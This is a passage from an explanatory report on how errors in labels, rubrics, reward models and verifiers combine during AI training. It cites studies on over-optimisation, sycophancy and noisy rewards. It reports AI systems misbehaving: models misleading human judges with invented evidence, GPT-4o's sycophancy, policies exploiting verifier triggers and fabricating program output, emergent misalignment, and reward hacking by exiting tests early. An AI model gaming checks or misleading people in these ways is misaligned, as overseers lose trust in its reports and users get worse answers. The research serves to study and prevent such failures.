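The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question that even one reviewer objected to, an approach they considered closer to FutureHouse's. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong. For the whole public set, Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4%, after two rounds of auditing and corrections. They also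 paid outsiders to report errors after the release.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as released, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had only a faulty explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so not all 1,143 had wrong keys. The test results suggest that roughly a quarter of the 2,500 questions had a change to their wording or key, because most models' gain on the full set was about 26% of their gain on the questions with such a change.

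The corrected questions were also easier than average. Before the corrections, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 14.4% on them and 33.4% on the whole exam. Afterwards it scored 52.5% and 43.3%. The selection effect would produce this pattern, because a fairly easy question could pass the filter if its key was wrong. However, Zhai and colleagues used language models to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs, although experts made the final decisions. If those suggestions swayed the experts, some of the new keys may match what models tend to say, and part of the gain would come from the correction process.

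## How errors combine across the stages of a pipeline

Slightly wrong instructions, a rubric that omits one criterion and pay that rushes people a little may each look tolerable alone, but such errors can compound in three ways. *Signal loss* occurs when each stage adds unrelated errors, so the final score becomes a weaker guide to the target. *Accumulation* occurs when several stages err in the same direction and their errors add up. *Selection* occurs when training favours high-scoring answers, including those whose scores are inflated by errors. Signal loss wastes effort, while accumulation and selection together can leave a model worse than it was before training.

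### Signal loss

Suppose the health assistant's developer could measure the true quality of every answer. Scores that follow the instructions perfectly have a correlation of 0.9 with true quality. The rubric's scores have a correlation of 0.85 with those, the contributors' scores 0.8 with the rubric's, and the reward model's scores 0.9 with the contributors'. If each stage adds independent Gaussian noise (bell-shaped errors unrelated to the answer or to earlier errors), the correlations multiply:

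0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.55

Suppose the assistant writes 16 answers to the headache question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n sampling*. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A score that tracked quality perfectly would therefore pick an answer that is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than the mean. With a correlation of 0.55, the gain is only 0.55 × 1.77, or about 0.97 standard deviations. To gain 1.77 with the weaker score, the developer would have to choose from about 900 answers.

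This kind of noise reduces the benefit of selection but never makes selection harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if a score is true quality plus independent Gaussian noise, each extra point of score corresponds, on average, to a fixed fraction of a point of quality. That fraction is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and noise. In the example it is 0.55², or about 30%. Because the fraction is always positive, answers with higher scores are still better on average.

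Selection does harm when it can favour outputs that contain a rewarded error. If extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, strong selection can cancel the improvement it would otherwise bring. If each increase in an error harms users more than the last but adds the same amount of reward, selection can push quality below its starting point.

### Accumulation

Suppose everyone involved slightly favours answers that sound confident and complete. Whoever writes the instructions asks for "the more thorough answer". The rubric's writer works from those instructions, so the rubric lists many facts to include and has no penalty for false certainty. Contributors paid per comparison have time to notice length and tone but not to check doses. The reward model learns from their choices and may rely on length and tone even more than they did, because these are easier to detect than a wrong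 dose.

Suppose a short, careful answer and a long, confident one are equally good, but each of the four stages adds 0.3 points to the long answer's lead in the Bradley-Terry model. One such shift would make the long answer win 57% of comparisons instead of 50%, which is easy to miss. All four would add up to 1.2 points, and the long answer would win 77%. If each shift were independently as likely to favour one answer as the other, the total would typically be about 0.6 points, in either direction equally often. Real shifts won't be equal or add so neatly, but errors with a common cause are much less likely to cancel out.

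Extra checks may not help, for the same reason that a majority vote can't correct a mistake that every contributor makes. Reviewers who follow the same instructions will approve the long answer, and contributors will pass golden questions written from the same rubric by choosing it. The developer would see high agreement and high pass rates, partly because of the shared error.

### How training enlarges a small preference

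How often an assistant gives overconfident answers depends on more than the reward model's 1.2-point preference for them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the step from reward to behaviour. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any trait. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(s × reward), where s is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

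Suppose 20% of the assistant's answers are overconfident before training, and the reward for these answers is 1.2 points higher than for the rest. Training raises the overconfident share to 45% at an optimisation strength of 1, 73% at 2 and 90% at 3. The 1.2-point difference is the same in all three cases, so the rise from 45% to 90% comes from stronger optimisation.

Shapira and colleagues prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(s × reward) is higher for answers with the trait than for those without it. As s grows, the highest-scoring answers dominate this average, so a few overconfident answers with very high scores can make overconfidence more common even if overconfident answers score lower on average. But if the original model almost never gives such answers, training has little to amplify. In their experiments, the reward was often higher for answers that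 agreed with false beliefs, and this difference predicted which way behaviour changed.

Such a preference can come from the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe earlier research on existing preference data that found people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Suppose a reward model scores answers accurately, except that one answer in 1,000 triggers a glitch, unrelated to quality, that adds between 100 and 10,000 points. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, it is almost always a good one, because only 1.6% of such groups contain a glitch. On average, its quality is 1.74 standard deviations above that of the average answer. With 100 answers, this gain rises to 2.27. With 1,000, a glitched answer usually wins and the gain falls to 1.19. With 10,000, the developer nearly always gets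 a glitched answer of average quality, so the gain is close to zero.

The glitch is a *heavy-tailed* error, meaning that extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve. The usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model is based on *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the model's answer probabilities have changed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can't rule out the problem when errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, even though their answers are no better than the original model's. A policy can do this by giving a glitched answer very occasionally. If the glitch is worth 1,000 points and the policy triggers it 1% of the time, the average reward rises by 10 points while 99% of answers stay the same.

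The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. This particular failure can't occur if the score has upper and lower limits, as the share of a rubric's points that an answer earns does. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked light-tailed, although they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise indefinitely.

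Whether errors are independent of quality matters as much as the tails of their distribution. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the reward model looks unbiased. But the highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors, so extreme selection brings average quality back to its starting level.

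In those examples, selection returns quality to its starting point. Quality can fall below that point when an error does increasing harm. Suppose k extra paragraphs change the value of a health answer by 0.6k − 0.1k². The first three paragraphs help, six leave the reader no better off, and eight make the answer 1.6 points worse. If contributors saw only answers with up to three extra paragraphs, the reward model might learn to add 0.3 points for each one and do the same for longer answers. It would then score the answer with eight extra paragraphs 2.4 points higher than the original. Gao and colleagues suggest that this kind of extrapolation explains most of the decline they observed. They had also seen InstructGPT-style training produce very long answers where a short one would have been better.

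### Over-optimisation in experiments

*Over-optimisation* occurs when further increases in the reward make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 without paying people for huge numbers of judgements. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality and to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised a language model against each one, and scored the results with the gold model.

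The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score closely followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The researchers fitted the formula to results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall. In these experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early.

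In this experiment, every label matched the standard of quality, so the decline came entirely from the last stage, where the smaller reward models imitated the labels imperfectly. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out another source of over-optimisation, a mismatch between the labels and what people want.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a formula of the same kind fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

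An average accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for how misranked answers affect the trained model. If the true quality of answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, strong enough optimisation with a perfect reward would raise the average from 0.50 to 0.90. With the same strength of optimisation, the formula still gives an average of 0.90 if the reward reverses the order of the worst half of the answers, but only 0.60 if it reverses the order of the best half. Both faulty rewards rank 75% of pairs correctly, so a simple accuracy test can't distinguish them.

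Contributors' shared preference for confident answers rarely decides comparisons between a good health answer and nonsense, because most contributors can tell them apart. It has far more influence when both answers look good, and training depends most on the reward in those cases.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on rubrics written by GPT-4.1, which also served as the standard of quality. The initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences on 66.2% of pairs of weaker answers but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones, counting ties as errors. Refining the rubrics by comparing excellent answers raised agreement on the stronger pairs to between 45.8% and 49.2%. In long training runs on health questions, policies trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, both when judged by GPT-4.1 and when tested on HealthBench. Policies trained with the most refined rubrics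 kept their gains much longer but eventually declined too. The refinement also changed the rubrics in other ways, so the runs support the theory but don't establish that greater accuracy on the stronger answers caused the improvement.

### Answers that people can't check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice over-optimisation. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. A reward model trained on human judgements scored the answers. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because people who check programs tend to write only a few simple tests themselves. New participants then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

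Participants approved of the trained models' work 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, but it was hardly more correct. They also accepted more of the wrong work. For programs, the share of wrong ones they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

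However, flaws in the training setup may explain much of this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passage. In their rerun, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign of reward hacking. They corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human participants.

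In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common in training. They also said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check long sources either.

The original result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead, and is more useful as an example of two faulty stages. The policy usually couldn't produce the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, so the main way left to raise the score was to argue more persuasively. The same could happen with a health assistant if it had no access to dosing information and contributors had no time to look it up.

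### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, caused it to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". It later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

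OpenAI's update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Slightly rewarding agreement while weakening the signal that limited it could have a large combined effect that separate tests would not reveal.

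Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and judged it partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would do well. The update also did well on the company's other standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

This is the company's own early assessment, and the company did not publish experiments that separate the effects of the changes. The case is still unusually good evidence that such errors can combine in a widely used product, because the company knew what was in the update and had reason to defend its decisions.

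### When the model's own answers shape the labels

In preference training, people usually compare answers from the model being trained. If the model's better answers share an unrelated trait, people will reward the trait along with the quality. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that this can train a bias into the model even when every label is correct.

Researchers trained a small model to respond to requests containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. A survey of human judges found a similar imbalance. GPT-4.1 was not favouring the word itself, since it usually ranked the version without "AI" higher when two answers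 were otherwise similar.

These labels didn't show why the better answers had won, and the reward model scored the version with the keyword higher in 77% of pairs with similar content. Reinforcement learning against that reward raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19% to 100%, and choosing the best of 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. The researchers also produced increases in more harmful habits, including sexist claims and brand promotion. A health assistant whose most accurate answers happened to name one brand of painkiller could learn to advertise that brand in the same way.

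An outside reward model didn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four that preferred answers without the keyword when the content was similar. The models still picked answers with the keyword more often, because those answers were better. The keyword did not spread when the researchers made the two kinds of answer equally good, but its share rose from 11% to 33% when they gave answers with the keyword even a slight advantage.

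The bias can also pass to a different model through the labels. The researchers used the skewed comparisons to train two models that had no built-in link between the keyword and quality. The keyword's share rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. Both increases were much smaller than in the original model. The researchers created the link deliberately in the main experiments, and it is still unclear whether ordinary training produces one strong enough to matter.

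### When stages correct one another

Later stages can also undo earlier errors, either because they have information that earlier stages lacked or because their own errors push the model in a different direction. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, the reward model had learned from general human preferences, which may be biased, but with access to the passage it still rewarded correct answers enough for accuracy to rise. OpenAI's main reward signal is an example of opposing errors, if the company is right that the signal had been offsetting the pull towards agreement.

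Collecting new labels during training can correct a reward model's extrapolation. Contributors who had seen only moderately long health answers would see the eight-paragraph ones and could reject them. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final true score by βd ln k, where β and d have the same roles as in the best-of-n formula. The estimate assumes that each round behaves like the first. The extra rounds would not recover what was lost to independent noise, and they can't correct a wrong dose that contributors fail to recognise.

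Hahm and colleagues tested how their planted keyword spread over repeated rounds. It spread as before in the second and third rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then, both answers in most of the new comparisons contained the keyword, so those comparisons did not train the reward model to favour it. But quality also improved more slowly, because the good answers and the keyword were closely linked.

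A check can stop an error only if its findings can change the outcome. Before OpenAI released the updated GPT-4o, some of the expert testers who judged it by talking to it said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the users in its trial liked it. OpenAI has since said it will block a release on the basis of such judgements, even when the measured results look good.

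## What reinforcement learning does with wrong rewards

A wrong label in supervised training applies to one example, but in reinforcement learning the policy keeps generating new answers, so a wrong reward can change how often the same error occurs. If a verifier wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, training may make the policy produce that kind more often, until the verifier is wrong about most of the policy's answers. Other errors only slow learning, and some have no effect because the policy never produces the answers that would trigger them.

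### How a wrong key or check becomes a wrong reward

Many verifiers give a reward of 1 to an answer they accept and 0 to one they reject, so they can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one.

Suppose the answer key for the paracetamol question says 6 tablets instead of 8. An answer of 8 then scores 0 and an answer of 6 scores 1, so one wrong key can produce both kinds of error. The damage depends on how often the policy answers 6. If it never does, every answer in the group scores 0, all the advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing from the question. If it sometimes answers 6, training pushes it towards the wrong dose.

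A dataset can therefore contain many wrong keys and still produce mostly correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that used the policy's most common answer to each question as the key. At the start of training, only 37% of the keys were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong key and so correctly earned no reward.

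Automated checkers add errors of their own. Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting right answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and the usual cause was an unexpected language, format or notation. Tests for computer programs tend to accept faulty programs because they cover only some cases. An automated attacker found a faulty repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Language models used as verifiers also tend to accept too many wrong answers. On one mathematics test, a language model passed 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker passed none of them but rejected 10.4% of right ones.

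### When the errors are random

Let a be the chance that a verifier passes a wrong answer, and b the chance that it rejects a right one. Right answers then earn 1 − b on average and wrong answers earn a. The gap between them is

J = 1 − a − b

The same factor, J, shrinks the differences between noisy labels. Suppose a verifier passes 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so J is 0.7. If half the answers in a group are right, the average reward is 0.55. A right answer earns 0.9 on average, 0.35 above the group's average, and a wrong one earns 0.35 below it. With a perfect verifier, both margins would be 0.5, so the errors multiply them by 0.7.

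Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does over a whole training run with group relative policy optimisation. Take a question with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, and let p be the chance that the policy gives the wrong one. On average, p changes at the rate

−η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction of learning. If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. If J is below zero, wrong answers earn more than right ones and gradually take over. The rate also falls towards zero when p is close to 0 or 1, so the policy learns fastest from questions that it gets right about half the time.

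The theory predicts that random errors slow training but do not change the final policy, as long as J is positive. When J is 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

This prediction assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, and that each update is small. It also assumes that the policy already gives a right answer occasionally, because training can't reinforce an answer that never appears. Finally, it assumes that there is no penalty for drifting from the original model. With a penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J leaves it with more wrong answers however long training lasts.

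Rad and colleagues tested the theory on 10,239 Python programming problems. They randomly flipped the test verdicts at chosen rates and trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model that solved about 12.8% of new problems before this training. The table gives averages over five runs.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | New problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
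| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed at zero, as predicted. But the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the results can't show whether they would eventually have caught up.

At a J of 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting right ones. The formula helps explain why, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.44 if the verifier accepts 70% of wrong programs. If it rejects 70% of right programs, rewards are rare and the standard deviation is 0.19, which makes early learning about 2.3 times as fast.

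Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which random flips reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Its training runs had a fixed length and a penalty for drift, so these drops are compatible with the theory. They still matter in practice because developers also have fixed budgets, which may run out before a policy catches up.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

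Real verifiers rarely err at random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when the errors depend on something in the answer. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can generate endless new ones and check every answer exactly. They introduced one error at a time into this perfect verifier, trained two open models for 500 steps, and measured how many answers were actually correct.

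| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No error | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
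| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo finished 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. When the verifier rejected a particular layout, it did little lasting damage because the models could stop using that layout. In an extreme version of this test, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers, and both then improved at arithmetic.

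The errors that gave wrong answers credit did far more damage. Once the policy began most answers with "Certainly", nearly all its answers earned the full reward. The rewards within a group no longer differed, so the policy had nothing more to learn from and its accuracy stalled.

The "python" error led training to replace the step-by-step arithmetic that the models could already do, because the verifier rewarded invented answers. The models wrote Python-like code, which nothing in the experiment could run, and then made up its output, rather than just adding the word "python" to a normal solution.

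Nobody could have predicted this collapse in accuracy using J. A verifier that accepts every answer containing "python" never rejects a right answer, so b is zero and J can't fall below zero. If the verifier's errors were random, the worst result would be drift. Accuracy collapsed because one recognisable kind of wrong answer earned the full reward every time, and the policy could produce it more easily than a right one.

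To explain why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to the answers containing it. Suppose two of four answers are right, and the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A trigger that appears in both right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of one third, while a trigger that appears only in wrong answers has −1.

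The researchers then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. Four of them show the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

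Phrases that usually appeared with right answers became more common as right answers did, and learning then stalled. One such phrase, "Reason step by", came from the instructions, and the policy learned to repeat the instructions instead of solving the sum. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was rarer. The policy learned to answer correctly without it, so the reward error had almost no effect.

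An error is therefore *exploitable* only if the policy can find the trigger and repeat it often enough for the reward to reinforce it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, another small model, never wrote "python" during training, and the same faulty verifier did not harm it. The reward also has to be reliable. When the "python" error fired 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer ended in complete collapse. When it fired half the time, the policy didn't exploit it and learned almost normally. One likely reason is that right answers always earned the reward, while wrong answers that triggered the error earned it only half the time.

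A verifier's error rate before training is a poor guide to these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted them on only one side of the right number. The new verifier made fewer errors at the start but did more harm, probably because it consistently pushed the policy's guesses in one direction.

The results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but the task was simple and the researchers chose the errors. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes similar failures with errors that nobody planted. One language-model judge tended to accept any answer that began like reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. By contrast, weak tests on short Python tasks raised the training reward without changing accuracy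 on new problems. Wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps, so the policy apparently found no way to exploit the tests.

### The dispute over how much noise training can tolerate

Some experiments seem to show that rewards hardly need to be correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points, rewarding answers that matched a wrong answer key raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4.

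A random reward has a J of zero, so the theory predicts no systematic improvement. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to *clipping*, a rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. They show that clipping tends to strengthen habits the model already has. This model had a habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, and it got 60.9% of problems right when it did so and 28.0% when it didn't. Random rewards made the habit more common. When the researchers turned clipping off, the gain was no longer reliable.

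They also rewarded any answer that contained the word "python". This improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, but a similar reward ruined the models in Egashira and colleagues' experiment. Conditional advantage explains the difference, because code accompanied right answers in the Qwen2.5-Math models and invented answers in Egashira and colleagues' models.

The gains from bad rewards mostly did not appear in Llama and OLMo models. They were also much smaller on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, ranging from −0.4 to 4.5 points. In a February 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without any real improvement in ability.

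Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for randomly chosen questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for correct rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

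Another of their results makes this tolerance less impressive. When they rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking any answers, the score still peaked at 70.2% before it declined. Most of the rise from 5% therefore didn't depend on knowing which answers were right. Checking answers added only about 5.6 points to the peak, and reversing 40% of the rewards removed 3.8 of those points. By this rough measure, the noise eliminated about two-thirds of the benefit of checking answers.

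Lv and colleagues also trained models on open-ended questions with reward models of different accuracy. A reward model that was 85% accurate gave results only slightly better than one that was 75% accurate, but at 65% the results were much worse.

Zhu and Kang (2026) challenge both papers in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They examined 20 of the supposedly wrong keys that Shao and colleagues had used and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to match the right answer when it was written in a different form. A fuller check, using language models and the researchers' own inspection of samples, removed 16.4% of the keys.

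Zhu and Kang then trained the same model on the 12,769 remaining problems, all with wrong answer keys. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. Training on wrong keys worked no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required box. The gap in scores grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

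These wrong keys were especially harmful because they came from the model's own mistakes. The model already tended to give those answers, so it earned far more reward with the wrong keys than with correct ones. When Zhu and Kang let the trained model try each problem several times, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

The experiments also used random whole numbers as keys, and the model's score fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. The simple theory predicts that the policy would drift rather than steadily get worse, because such keys rarely match any answer, right or wrong, so J is close to zero.

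Correct answer keys hidden among the wrong ones can explain part of the gain that Shao and colleagues saw with wrong keys, but not the gain from random rewards, which used no keys, or the results of Lv and colleagues, who reversed rewards at random. Zhu and Kang therefore go too far in calling the earlier findings invalid. They object to the random reversals because errors in real datasets depend on the question, which is a fair reason not to apply Lv and colleagues' results to faulty answer keys.

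### A test on ordinary human mistakes

Zhu and Kang's most useful experiment for a developer who buys labels involved accidental human errors. It used BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases, each paired with a query that should retrieve the answer. Writing the query takes care because the question may be ambiguous and the right query depends on how the database stores its information.

The researchers randomly sampled 600 training items. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and they found that 372 items (62%) needed correcting. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original items and on the corrected ones. The verifier ran the model's query and the reference query and gave a reward of 1 if the results matched.

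On a separate test whose errors other people had corrected, models trained on the original items scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected items. Each comparison used the same 600 items, so the corrections are the most likely cause of the gap. The models were also large enough that the result probably isn't limited to small ones. But an error rate of 62% is extremely high, and the experiment doesn't measure how much a 5% error rate would lower scores. The people who corrected the training items and those who corrected the test may also have resolved some ambiguous questions in the same way, which would favour the corrected set.

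### Which conflicts remain

Lv and colleagues found that training tolerates noisy rewards, while Zhu and Kang found that wrong rewards reduced performance. Gupta and Joshi explain much of this disagreement by the type of error. Random reversals spread the undeserved reward over many different wrong answers, so no single mistake gains much. But a wrong answer key that matches a common mistake rewards that mistake every time the question comes up.

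Other findings conflict with the theory or with each other. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise poorly, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. J was still 0.4 in that case, so the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues also argue that reversing the rewards of single answers does little harm compared with reversing the rewards of all answers to a question. According to the survey, Plesner and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Reversing the rewards of 10% of single answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing the rewards of all answers to up to 15% of questions lowered them by less than two.

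Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped Qwen models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems in the training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could supply the rest of the problem in 54.6% of cases, while a Llama model could do so in 3.8%. On newly made problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by tracing how bad rewards activate memorised answers inside the model.

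But memorisation may not explain every case. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains on data that the researchers believe the model had not seen, and attributes them to changes in the variety of the model's answers. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that bad rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle. A developer who tests a cheap source of labels on one familiar model and one old benchmark could therefore easily conclude that label quality doesn't matter.

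### Whether bad behaviour spreads to other tasks

Wrong rewards can damage abilities that the training task never tested. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with uncorrected reward errors reduced a small Llama model's score on a general science test from 73.9% to 43.9%. This loss of ability is different from a change in how the model treats people.

Narrow training can also cause the second kind of change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to programming. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humans.

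Incorrect advice can have the same effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes open models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Some gave misaligned answers to up to 40% of unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, extended the finding to reinforcement learning by using a grader that rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers.

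The OpenAI researchers also mixed correct and incorrect advice to see how much incorrect advice it took to cause broad misalignment. The threshold was between 25% and 75% of the examples, depending on the subject. A health dataset with a few wrong doses in every hundred answers falls well below that range, but it could still teach the assistant those wrong doses.

The apparent purpose of the bad examples matters as well as their number. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misalignment disappeared, although the code was the same. One interpretation is that the original examples taught the model to act like an assistant that harms its users, while the revised ones showed an assistant doing what users asked. Contributors' honest mistakes usually appear among many sound answers and don't suggest a wish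 to do harm, so they are less likely to cause broad misalignment.

Errors also reach models through faulty verifiers. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such cheating. One method was to end the program early with a signal that all the tests had passed.

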